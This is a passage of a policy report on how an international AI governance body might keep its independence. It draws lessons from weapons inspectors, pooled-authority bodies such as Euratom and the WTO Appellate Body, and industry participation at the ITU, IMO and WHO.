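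The commission had serious reasons for working this way. Few people outside the weapons programmes of large states knew what to look for. Iraq was hiding documents and moving equipment ahead of inspections, and the UN had no intelligence service. With governments' help, the commission destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and in 1995 got Iraq to admit that it had produced biological ones.

From the mid-1990s the commission also intercepted Iraqi communications to learn how officials were hiding weapons. It depended on governments for the equipment and much of the decoding and translation. The same conversations could show where Saddam Hussein's bodyguards were, because the units that protected him were also suspected of hiding weapons. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections for its own spying. According to the *Washington Post*, American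 agents had secretly built listening devices into the commission's remote monitoring system, which let them overhear the Iraqi military. Richard Butler, the commission's last chairman, denied letting it become a tool of American intelligence.

The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the commission never returned. Outside influence had come through staffing and information. The commission formally answered to the Security Council, but this gave its leaders little protection, because they could not tell what borrowed experts told their own governments or what else borrowed equipment recorded. The commission's findings about weapons may have been accurate throughout, but its independence failed because the inspections were also used for spying, and Iraq's old complaint about spies turned out to be partly true.

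In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, which Blix led from 2000.

| | Special Commission | Its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' employer | Mostly their own governments | The UN, under the Charter's ban on outside instructions |
| Source of money | Governments at first, later partly Iraqi oil | A fixed 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil sales under a UN programme |
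| Intelligence | Exchanged with governments | Accepted from governments, with nothing given in return |

The funding rule resembles the central pool in Gujarat. The inspected party paid, but the Security Council had fixed the share, and neither Iraq nor a donor could reduce it after an unwelcome report. Some former inspectors objected to the new staffing rule, complaining that the successor passed over the most experienced people because they had worked for governments, and that newly trained UN employees would be easier to deceive.

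The new commission showed that it could report findings that displeased both sides. Between November 2002 and March 2003 it made more than 700 inspections. It found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range and had about 70 of them destroyed, over Iraqi objections. It did not find the chemical and biological weapons that Washington and London said Iraq had. Blix later said that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence services had suggested, and none of it was a weapon of mass destruction.

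An AI body would also need borrowed specialists and software, so it would be tempted to copy the Special Commission's arrangement. Hiring its own inspectors and running its own monitoring equipment, as Blix's commission tried to do, would make it slower to start, but governments opening their data centres would have less reason to suspect that a rival was spying on them.

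## Case histories of pooled authority

Weapons inspectors depend on governments because governments control the sites, the equipment and the material. Some states have tried to reduce this dependence by pooling authority. They gave, or planned to give, an international body ownership of a dangerous material, the right to tax an industry or final authority in legal disputes, and gave up some of their own vetoes. This should make it harder for a single government to interfere. In practice, governments that disliked what such a body did often bypassed it without amending its treaty.

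### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946 the US State Department asked a group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. They decided that inspection alone would fail. If nations ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out whether the staff of a legal plant were secretly diverting material. The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) that it is "far easier to discover an operation that should not be going on".

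The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery and plant needed to make a bomb. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the motive. Nations and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as running research reactors. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a weapon.

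The consultants also asked what would happen if a host country seized the Authority's plants, since no international guard could prevent it. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among many countries. A seizure would then warn the other countries, which would have similar plants on their own soil, and the seizing country would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

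Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It left more of the mining to private companies and added punishment for violations. Baruch wanted the Security Council's permanent members to have "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" (speech text in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The United States would stop making bombs and hand over its knowledge, but in stages, and only once the system of control was working.

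Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss's *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

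Gromyko objected to more than punishment. In March 1947 he said that the Authority would have a majority whose goodwill the Soviet Union could not count on, and that it would interfere in the economic life of states, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. His fear about the majority was reasonable after a vote of ten to none. The order of the stages also favoured the United States. An early stage was a survey of uranium deposits, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources while the Americans still had their bombs and could still back out.

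Better terms probably would not have persuaded Stalin, though. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Some Americans thought the veto dispute was irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that there were more than enough reasons for failure. By mid-1946 the American government had itself given up hope of agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

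The Authority's history shows how hard it is to get rivals to start pooling, but not whether the Authority would have stayed independent, because nobody ever set it up. Any order of steps gives somebody an advantage, and a state that expects to be outvoted will want to keep its veto. International ownership would probably be harder still for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, which existed in only a few places, whereas private companies develop most AI and businesses around the world already use it.

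### The European Coal and Steel Community

A few years later, six countries did pool control of two strategic industries, coal and steel. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty for the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, partly so that none of them could secretly rearm. They gave much of the control to a nine-member executive, the High Authority, whose members served six-year terms and could not take instructions from any government. The High Authority could fine companies, break up cartels and lend money for modernisation, and its decisions bound companies directly.

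The High Authority also had its own income, so no government could punish it by withholding dues. It could charge coal and steel producers up to 1 per cent of the average value of their output without asking the governments, but needed a two-thirds vote of their ministers to charge more. By mid-1953 the rate was 0.9 per cent.

Its power over production was weaker. In a "manifest crisis" it could set quotas, but only with the consent of the Council of Ministers, where each government had a seat. Consent normally required at least four of the six votes, including France's or West Germany's, the two largest producers.

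The crisis came in 1958, when industry was switching to oil and importers were still bringing in cheap American coal. Unsold coal at the mines rose from 7 million to 22 million tons within a year. The High Authority asked for quotas on production and imports. On 14 May 1959, the ministers of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for the quotas, and those of France, West Germany and Italy voted against, according to CVCE's *The Special Council of Ministers (4-14 May 1959)* and a press report in the same Luxembourg archive.

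The opponents had different reasons. West Germany preferred tariffs on coal from outside the Community and taxes on other fuels, Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal, and the French thought that cutting their output to help Belgium would export unemployment to France, according to Time's *Western Europe Old Habits*. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the Council, denied that the Council was taking any power away from the High Authority and said it had only declined to let the Authority use a new one, according to the press report in CVCE (1997).

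Legally he was right. The founders had made the High Authority's strongest power depend on the governments' agreement, and the governments disagreed, so it could not use that power even though nobody had captured it or cut its income. In October 1980 the governments did agree that there was a crisis, this time in steel, and the resulting quotas lasted until 1988. An AI body that needed its members' consent to halt a dangerous training run would probably be unable to act unless they agreed that there was an emergency.

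The High Authority had its own income from a levy, but that did not keep it a separate institution either. In July 1967 the governments merged it with the executives of two newer communities to form a single Commission. The levy continued under the Commission into the 1990s, and the treaty expired in 2002.

### Euratom

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is the closest precedent for pooled control of a scarce strategic input. The same six countries founded it in 1957, when they expected uranium to be scarce and nuclear power to grow quickly. On paper, its control of nuclear fuel resembles a peaceful, regional version of the 1946 plan.

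Euratom's authority rests on two legal devices. The first is ownership. Euratom owns all the plutonium and enriched uranium that its members produce or import under its safeguards. But the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) also gives whoever lawfully holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, health rules and the rights of a supply agency. A power company can therefore keep and use its fuel within those limits, while Euratom holds the legal title. Euratom does not own material for weapons, which is outside the safeguards, so it never owned the plutonium in the first atomic bomb France tested, in 1960.

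The other device is a monopoly held by the Euratom Supply Agency. The agency has the first option to buy ores and nuclear fuel produced in member states, and only it may sign contracts to supply them, whether they come from inside or outside the Community. The monopoly was meant to give all users equal access. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France defended the monopoly as non-negotiable in December 1956 while asking for ten years of preferential supplies for itself. West Germany, which wanted to build up its own industry, objected.

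Member states and their companies soon bypassed the monopoly. From 1960 the agency's rules let users negotiate directly with uranium producers and then submit the finished contract to the agency. The treaty allowed the agency to charge a fee on transactions to cover its costs, but the governments postponed the fee in 1960 and have never introduced it. The agency has therefore depended on the Community's budget.

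France went further and claimed that the supply rules had lapsed. The treaty provided for a review of the rules after seven years, and the governments had failed to agree on new ones. France's atomic energy commission made deals without the agency. The Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that the rules were still in force and that France had broken them. The ruling preserved the monopoly in law, but by then most users were accustomed to arranging their own supplies, and uranium had turned out to be plentiful.

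The agency kept some power. In the 1990s it limited purchases of cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, and the European courts upheld its refusal to let a German power company buy as much as it wanted. It still signs contracts and monitors the market. According to EU Monitor's *Euratom Supply Agency*, it also recommends that power companies hold stocks and vary their suppliers.

An AI body could own advanced chips on the same terms. If it held title to 100,000 chips but the companies renting them had an unlimited right of use, it would know where the chips were supposed to be and might be able to recall them after a serious violation, but it would have no say over what anyone trained on them. A sole buyer of chips would have more influence while chips were scarce, because it could decide who got them, but companies would press to deal directly with manufacturers once supply improved.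 Governments would also ask for a military exemption, and if they got one, a developer could escape the rules by moving a training run to a military data centre. This would be easier with chips than with plutonium, because people can use chips remotely from another country.

### The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body, which opened in 1995, hears appeals in trade disputes. It has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once. Their rulings bind the parties unless every WTO member, including the country that won, votes to reject them, which has never happened. But each appointment needs the consent of every WTO member, which is the same weakness as in the earlier example of five states that must agree on each new judge.

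The United States quietly used this power in 2011, when it declined to support a second term for its own national, Jennifer Hillman, and in 2016 it blocked a second term for a member from another country.

| Date | What happened | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | United States refuses a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing his rulings; another member's final term ends | 5, then 7 again in December |
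| June to December 2017 | Two terms end and one member resigns; United States blocks the search for successors | 4 |
| September 2018 | United States refuses a second term to Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing of Mauritius | 3 |
| 10 December 2019 | Two more terms end | 1 |
| 30 November 2020 | The last term ends | 0 |

With fewer than three members, the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals. The United States also insisted on cutting the Body's funding. The WTO's 2020 budget left only 100,000 Swiss francs for members' fees.

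The United States began complaining well before Donald Trump took office. It objected that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, kept hearing cases after their terms had ended, re-examined facts that lower panels had settled, gave opinions on questions that didn't need answering and treated their own past rulings as binding. Its main complaint was that they invented obligations the members had never agreed to.

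Its main example was "zeroing", an American method of determining whether foreign companies are dumping goods, which means selling them abroad for less than at home. Suppose an exporter sells one machine in America for 10 dollars less than at home and another for 10 dollars more. The average difference is zero, but under zeroing, officials count the second sale as 0 instead of −10, so the average becomes 5 dollars and they can impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the method. The American government argued that negotiators had deliberately left open whether it was allowed.

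Other members accepted some of these criticisms. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted principles that would have enforced the deadline, stopped judges from working after their terms expired and told them not to add obligations. The United States said that rewording the rules was pointless until members understood why the judges had ignored the existing ones. This was a serious question about accountability, since the other members also had no practical way to correct a ruling. But the United States was using its power over appointments to shut down the court for every member, including those with no part in the dispute.

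The other WTO members might have outvoted the United States. Pieter Jan Kuijper, a former head of the WTO's legal division, argued in 2017 that members could fill the posts by majority vote, because the WTO's founding agreement allows voting when consensus fails. They did not try. Many doubted that a vote would be legal, and it might have driven the United States out of the organisation.

In April 2020, the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up an interim arrangement for appeals in World Trade Organization disputes, which are heard by arbitrators drawn from a pool of ten. The arrangement now has more than 50 members, counting each EU state, but it has heard very few appeals and does not bind non-members such as the United States and India. In disputes the arrangement does not cover, a country that loses before a panel can appeal to the organization's Appellate Body, which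 has no judges, so the case stays unresolved. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

On 23 June 2026 the United States blocked a request to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies for the 98th time, although 130 members supported the request (Kanth, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, 2026). In April the United States had said that members had still not addressed its "fundamental concerns" (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

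The case fits the prediction that opponents attack appointments when they cannot override decisions. It is a weak test, though, because scholars developed their ideas about such rules partly with the Appellate Body in mind. One remedy is to keep officials in place until their successors arrive. The Appellate Body already had a limited form of this, since its working rules let departing members finish their cases, but the United States objected even to that.

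### The Tribunal of the Southern African Development Community

The Southern African Development Community (SADC) is a group of states that includes South Africa, Zimbabwe and Tanzania. Its Tribunal began work in 2005 and, unusually, accepted complaints from individuals. Governments had wanted a credible court partly to impress European donors and investors, according to E-International Relations' *Silencing a Supranational Court*.

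In November 2008 the Tribunal ruled for Mike Campbell and 78 other claimants, mostly white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had taken. It found that Zimbabwe had discriminated against them by race and denied them a hearing in court, and that it owed them compensation. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the Tribunal reported this to the Summit, the meeting of SADC's heads of state, which had the power to impose penalties.

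The Summit suspended the court instead. In August 2010 it ordered a review of the Tribunal's role and did not renew the judges' expiring terms. The independent expert who did the review found in early 2011 that the Tribunal was lawful and, according to Business Day, recommended that the Summit appoint judges so that work could continue. In May 2011 the Summit instead barred the Tribunal from taking new cases and chose not to replace the departing judges, as IAReporter described in *Southern African governments move to rein in international tribunal*. The following year the leaders agreed to negotiate a new protocol limiting the court to disputes between states. They adopted it in 2014, but too few states have ratified it for it to take effect.

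tralac's *What future now for the SADC Tribunal* argues that all this was unlawful, because governments could change the Tribunal's powers only through the amendment procedure in its protocol. The objection had little effect at the time, since the only body that might have ruled on it was the one they had suspended. National courts were more useful. South African courts let the farmers seize Zimbabwean government property in Cape Town to recover legal costs. In 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the country's president had acted unlawfully by helping to suspend the Tribunal, and South Africa withdrew its signature from the new protocol. Neither step reopened the court.

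Governments that try to weaken an international court do not always succeed. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) compares three regional courts that had each angered a member state. The Gambia tried to weaken the West African court after rulings about the mistreatment of journalists, but the other governments refused. Kenya got changes to the East African court, including a new appeals chamber, but the court survived. Zimbabwe got nearly everything it wanted in its campaign against the southern African court. The courts' founding texts were fairly similar, so they do not easily explain the difference. Regional officials, lawyers' associations and other groups had more chance to influence the decision in West Africa, whereas in southern Africa the heads of state settled the matter largely among themselves.

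### What protected the European Central Bank and the Court of Justice

The European Central Bank and the European Union's highest court have offended powerful governments many times and kept working. Four protections probably helped, though they did not shield both institutions equally.

Changing the EU's treaties requires the agreement of all 27 governments and ratification in every country. A government that wants to curb the Court or rewrite the bank's mandate therefore has to persuade every other government, some of which usually benefit from the existing rule. But unanimity protects an institution only if some government is prepared to object, and in southern Africa no government openly defended the Tribunal when its survival was at stake.

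The European Central Bank (ECB) is protected by having its own income, which comes from issuing banknotes and from investments. The Court lacks this protection because the EU budget pays for it. The ECB lost 1.3 billion euros in 2023 and 7.9 billion in 2024, and carried the losses forward without asking governments for money. Its six executive board members serve a single eight-year term, whereas the Court's judges can be reappointed and rely on the secrecy of their votes.

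National courts are probably the EU Court of Justice's most important protection. When a case in a Dutch court, for example, depends on EU law, the Dutch judges can ask the Court what the law means, and must then apply the answer. Since the 1960s the Court has held that EU law overrides conflicting national law, so a government that wants to ignore a ruling often has to defy its own judges. By contrast, Zimbabwe's High Court refused to enforce the SADC Tribunal's Campbell ruling, and the WTO's Appellate Body never had national courts to enforce its rulings.

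This protection has limits. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court declared that the Court of Justice had overstepped its powers by approving the ECB's bond purchases, and gave the ECB three months to justify them. The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued. But the dispute showed that national judges can withdraw their support.

Leaving is also very expensive, because a state cannot leave the Court or the euro and keep the rest of its membership. In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day for keeping a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from its EU grants. Britain left the EU, partly to escape the Court's authority, and its official budget forecaster assumes that productivity will be 4 per cent lower in the long run as a result.

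The ECB also shows how an individual can be protected. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the head of the country's central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties on suspicion of bribery. He sat on the ECB's governing council, so the Court of Justice could hear the case, and in February 2019 it annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. José Bustani won a similar ruling after losing his post at the chemical weapons organisation, but it awarded him only money. The protection Rimšēvičs received is less comforting because a Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023, though he appealed.

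An AI body could copy some of this. Its founders could write a treaty that is hard to amend, give its officials single long terms and fund it with a levy. They could not easily get American and Chinese courts to enforce its decisions. Members would also lose little by leaving unless membership came with something valuable, such as the market access that Macron has suggested, or a supply of chips.

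### The price of so much protection

Critics think the two European institutions have become too hard to correct. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, argues that the Court of Justice turned detailed economic rules in the treaties into something like a constitution. In most countries, parliament can change competition or trade law with an ordinary vote. But when the Court interprets an EU treaty, a single government can block any correction, so voters have almost no way to reverse the decision. Governments have occasionally managed to correct the Court. In 1991 they agreed on a protocol limiting the cost of a ruling on equal pensions for men and women, but they needed every member's signature.

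Critics have complained that the ECB used its independence to push policies outside its mandate. In August 2011 its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, sent a confidential letter urging Italy to cut its deficit faster, reform pensions and make it easier to dismiss workers. The bank was then deciding whether to buy Italian government bonds, and Italy badly needed it to. Defenders reply that the bank could not responsibly buy the bonds of a country whose finances were getting worse, but no voter had given it authority over Italian labour law.

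An AI evaluator with power to delay a model's release might be tempted in the same way. It could ask a company for changes unrelated to safety, and the company might comply to avoid a delay. Founders who give such a body strong protection against governments therefore also need to define its tasks narrowly and let somebody challenge it in court.

### The cases together

| Body | Lever that states used | Formal protection | Result |
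|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Refusal to join | No veto over punishment | Never created |
| High Authority | Votes | Own levy, ban on instructions | Refused quotas in 1959, merged in 1967 |
| Euratom Supply Agency | Money, and deals that bypassed it | Legal ownership and supply monopoly | Survives, with much less control than its treaty gives it |
| WTO Appellate Body | Appointments, money | Rulings stand unless all members object | No quorum since December 2019 |
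| SADC Tribunal | Votes, appointments | Protocol with its own amendment procedure | Suspended since 2010 |
| European Central Bank | Attempted removal of one governor | Unanimous treaty change, own income, single terms | Still independent |
| Court of Justice | Defiance of rulings, departure of one state | Unanimous treaty change, national courts | Still independent |

These cases are in the table because they are famous, either for a dramatic event or for the institution's unusual power, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how often pooled authority fails. They leave out bodies that work quietly and bodies that fade. Fading may be common, since the political scientist Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), classified more than a third of the international economic organisations she studied as neither dead nor achieving much. The two European successes also provide less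 evidence than two independent cases would, because they have the same members and rest on the same treaties, and a state would have to give up the single market to escape either one completely.

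## Case histories of bodies in which companies take part

Power companies weakened Euratom's monopoly from outside by arranging their own uranium supplies. Some other international bodies let companies take part in their work, mainly because companies know more than most governments about the ships, networks or medicines involved. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) makes the same argument about AI, which private companies are pioneering, though Microsoft has an obvious interest in companies being included.

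Companies can take part in five ways.

| Route | Example | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Formal seat | International Telecommunication Union | Joins in its own name, pays a fee and submits proposals |
| Place in a state's delegation | International Maritime Organization | Sends its staff as that state's delegates |
| Paid certification | Ship classification societies | Chooses and pays the firm that inspects it |
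| Expert advice | World Health Organization | Pays scientists who also advise the body |
| Sponsorship by a member state | International Seabed Authority | Finds a state to back its application |

Critics often count company representatives, but a count only shows that they were present. There is much less evidence that they influenced decisions, meaning that the decisions probably would have gone differently without them.

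### Seats without votes at the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards for communication networks. It has 194 member states, and companies can join as "sector members" for an annual fee.

The ITU's sector members may propose standards, send engineers to the study groups that draft them, and chair those groups. But only member states have a vote, one each, at the conference that elects the ITU's leaders and sets its financial limits, and at the conferences that revise the treaty on radio frequencies.

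Most technical standards go through a fast procedure. Once a study group agrees on a text, states and companies have four weeks to comment, and the text becomes a standard if nobody objects. If an objection persists, the member states in the study group decide. Standards with consequences for policy or regulation go through a slower procedure, in which only governments can approve them.

Companies have most influence at the drafting stage. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance, and that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. A company that writes the first draft can base it on what its own products already do, and its competitors then have to catch up.

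Drafting a proposal did not guarantee its adoption once other governments were paying attention. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed "New IP", a redesign of the basic rules for how computers exchange data over the internet. The United States and European governments opposed it, and the ITU did not adopt it. Huawei had its own government's support, so neither episode shows what a company could achieve alone.

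The case for letting companies take part is strong here, because their engineers build the networks and can tell whether a standard will work. Few governments employ enough people who can judge that. An AI body would have the same reason to let developers draft its testing standards. Even if governments kept every vote, they could end up choosing among tests that the developers knew their models would pass.

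### Company staff in national delegations

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping. It gives observer seats to trade associations and environmental groups. Companies can also take part as members of a national delegation, because each government chooses its own delegates.

*Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), by InfluenceMap, a think tank that studies corporate lobbying on climate, found that business interests partly represented 31 per cent of the countries at a recent meeting of the International Maritime Organization's environment committee. The Ecologist's *UN shipping climate talks ‘captured by industry lobbyists'* gave the figure as 31 of 100 member states. The anti-corruption group Transparency International (2018) found that Brazil's delegation to the committee's July 2017 meeting included five advisers from Vale, a mining company with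 large shipping interests, and that eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 representatives worked for a private company, International Registries.

International Registries was there because it runs the Marshall Islands' ship register. Every merchant ship sails under a country's flag and follows that country's rules. Open registries accept ships from owners anywhere and compete for their business with low taxes and light regulation. Transparency International's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change* reported that five registers held 52 per cent of the world's commercial fleet: Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas. These states paid 43.5 per cent of members' contributions to the IMO, which depend largely on the size of a state's fleet.

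Fleet size also affects lawmaking, because IMO treaties typically take effect only when enough states have ratified them and those states together have a specified share of the world's tonnage. Shipowners can move to another flag, so a government that relies partly on registration fees has a reason to keep them content, which a ban on company delegates would not remove.

The IMO's spokesperson told The Ecologist that choosing delegates was a domestic matter for each state. Marine Link's *IMO Contests 'Corporate Capture' Report* (2017) reports that Kitack Lim, then the Secretary-General, disputed InfluenceMap's account. Reform was slow to start. Several states asked in 2018 for a review of industry's role, but the United States, Britain, Japan, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others did not want the working group even to discuss it.

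### How much the company delegates achieve

In *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, Psaraftis and Kontovas found that official affiliations understate some companies' presence at the environment committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO). They drew on their own experience of the committee, its lists of delegates and more than 10,000 submissions. DNV GL, a firm that certifies ships, had ten people at the committee's April 2018 meeting: four with Germany, four with Norway and two with the certifiers' own association. An employee of Lloyd's Register, another such firm, was listed only as a representative of a professional institute.

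A large presence does not always come with influence, however. Four of Greece's ten delegates came from its shipowners' union, and Greek owners control the world's largest fleet. Yet Greece ranked only 17th in submissions to the safety and environment committees. Psaraftis and Kontovas could think of only one recent major case in which Greece had influenced the rules, the IMO's 2004 reversal of a plan to require double hulls on bulk carriers.

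They found no proof that the industry was deliberately delaying climate rules, and they thought InfluenceMap's scoring was crude because it marked down any company that opposed a measure, even for technical reasons. They thought the main obstacle was a dispute over whether developing countries should have lighter duties. But they conceded that intent is very difficult or impossible to prove, and Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent.

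A dispute about ballast water provides better evidence of influence. Ships take on this water for stability in one port and release it in another, often with living organisms in it. A 2004 treaty required some new ships to treat the water from 2009, using equipment that did not yet exist. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main shipowners' association, asked for a delay. A review group thought the equipment would probably be ready, and in 2007 the environment committee declined to grant the delay. Four months later the IMO's full assembly, on the Secretary-General's initiative, exempted the ships due to comply in 2009. Further postponements followed, and the treaty took effect only in 2017.

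In *Breaking Through*, Prehn (2025) uses this case to argue against the idea of capture. He thinks the people chairing the meetings have the most influence over disputed decisions, because they choose the options and when to decide. Prehn took part in IMO negotiations for many years, formerly worked for an industry association and had a grant from a Danish maritime fund, so he knows the process well but is not a neutral witness. His own evidence also allows a less innocent explanation, because one option in the IMO's legal advice matched the Chamber's proposal so closely that he considers it possible that the Chamber and the secretariat had some prior arrangement. If so, shipowners worked through officials to get a delay that most member states did not want, and a count of delegates would not have revealed this.

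The shipowners warned that equipment could pass the IMO's approval tests and still fail at sea, and the IMO made those tests stricter in 2016. Their knowledge was both valuable and hard to check because few governments had fitted such equipment to a ship.

### The postponed vote on shipping emissions

In April 2025 the environment committee approved draft rules, the Net-Zero Framework, that would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above a threshold. The money would reward cleaner ships and help countries vulnerable to climate change. Members met in October to adopt the rules, but President Trump had threatened sanctions against countries that voted in favour, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. HeadTopics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* reports that the threats also included visa restrictions and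 that governments then approved a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49. It needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting the rules needed two thirds.

States were still divided after the extra year. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that, after talks in September 2026, observers thought at least two thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers still opposed the framework. On 4 December, members put off adoption again, until October 2027, and they may replace the plan with a weaker one, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*.

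It is hard to blame shipping companies for most of this, since the threats came from a government. Companies were at best lukewarm about the plan, but the International Chamber of Shipping had proposed a global charge on emissions in 2021. In May 2026 it said governments should adopt a comprehensive framework as soon as possible, though it also expected further changes to the text, according to Marine Link's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026). By November, a source told the news agency AFP that the industry doubted the IMO's ability to manage such large sums.

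The registry states may have played a part. Campaigners listed Panama and Liberia among the countries applying pressure against the framework, according to Il Nautilus' *Shipping* (2026). PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) notes that the IMO's Secretary-General is from Panama and the committee's chair is from Liberia. Under Prehn's theory, a chair matters a great deal. But the same chair presided when the committee approved the draft in 2025, so his nationality is weak evidence of the registry states' influence.

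The United States threatened states with visa and trade measures, which the IMO does not control. An AI body could exclude every company employee from its meetings and still lose a vote to such threats. A secret ballot would make it harder to punish individual states for their votes, but it would also hide from citizens how their government voted.

### Shipowners and the firms that inspect them

The state whose flag a ship flies is responsible for checking that the ship is safe. Many flag states have too few surveyors for this, so they authorise classification societies, such as DNV and Lloyd's Register, to inspect and certify ships. The shipowner chooses and pays one of the societies that the flag state accepts. The same arrangement produced false reports in Gujarat. Societies also sell other services to shipowners and shipyards, so a society that inspects strictly could lose that business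 as well as the inspection fee.

Shipowners can switch classification societies, and some societies are much less reliable than others, so an owner looking for leniency can find it. Inspectors in European and Canadian ports check foreign ships under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. They publish a ranking of societies based on how often inspectors detain ships for faults that the society was responsible for catching. The large societies do well, but a few small ones do badly.

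In 1998 the owner of the *Erika*, an ageing tanker under the Maltese flag, moved it from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA. In December 1999, a few weeks after a RINA survey, the ship broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts convicted RINA of negligence, and the country's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. RINA, a reputable society, had certified an unsafe ship soon after winning its owner's business, but the case does not show that the owner switched to get an easier inspection. Owners also switch for lower prices or because they have bought a ship from someone who used another society. Counting switches would therefore exaggerate how often owners seek easier inspections.

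Several things limit the conflict of interest. The large societies have agreed to pass on a ship's records when it moves between them, so that an owner cannot escape overdue repairs, and they tightened these rules after the *Erika* sank. EU law forbids a recognised society to depend substantially on one company for its revenue. Insurers often insist on a reputable society. Port inspection is probably the most important check, because the inspectors work for countries whose coasts are at risk and the owner cannot choose them. Countries that import AI services could provide a similar check if they had their own access to the models. A rule against depending on one client would be harder to apply in AI, where a handful of developers would provide nearly all the business.

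Flag states and the IMO rely on classification societies because the societies employ engineers who understand hulls and engines. The societies' international association has submitted more papers to the IMO since 2010 than any member state except the United States, Japan and Germany. The societies help write the rules, check ships against them, and earn money from the ships' owners. Psaraftis and Kontovas suggest that societies should be allowed to send people to the IMO only in their own association's delegation. The IMO would then keep access to their expertise, and it would be clear whom they represented.

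### The World Health Organization's pandemic advisers

On 11 June 2009 WHO declared that a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", had caused a pandemic. Drug companies stood to make money from the declaration, because some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, acted on the advice of an emergency committee. WHO kept the members' names secret to shield them from outside pressure.

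The pandemic killed fewer people than many had feared, and critics asked who had gained from the alarm. In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *British Medical Journal* that several scientists who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had received payments from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which made the two main influenza drugs, Tamiflu and Relenza. WHO had not published the scientists' interests with the guidance. The same month, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, criticised WHO's secrecy. WHO named the committee's members in August, when it declared the pandemic over.

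The official review, by a committee of outside experts led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, appeared in May 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names secret and for lacking good procedures to disclose and manage conflicts of interest.

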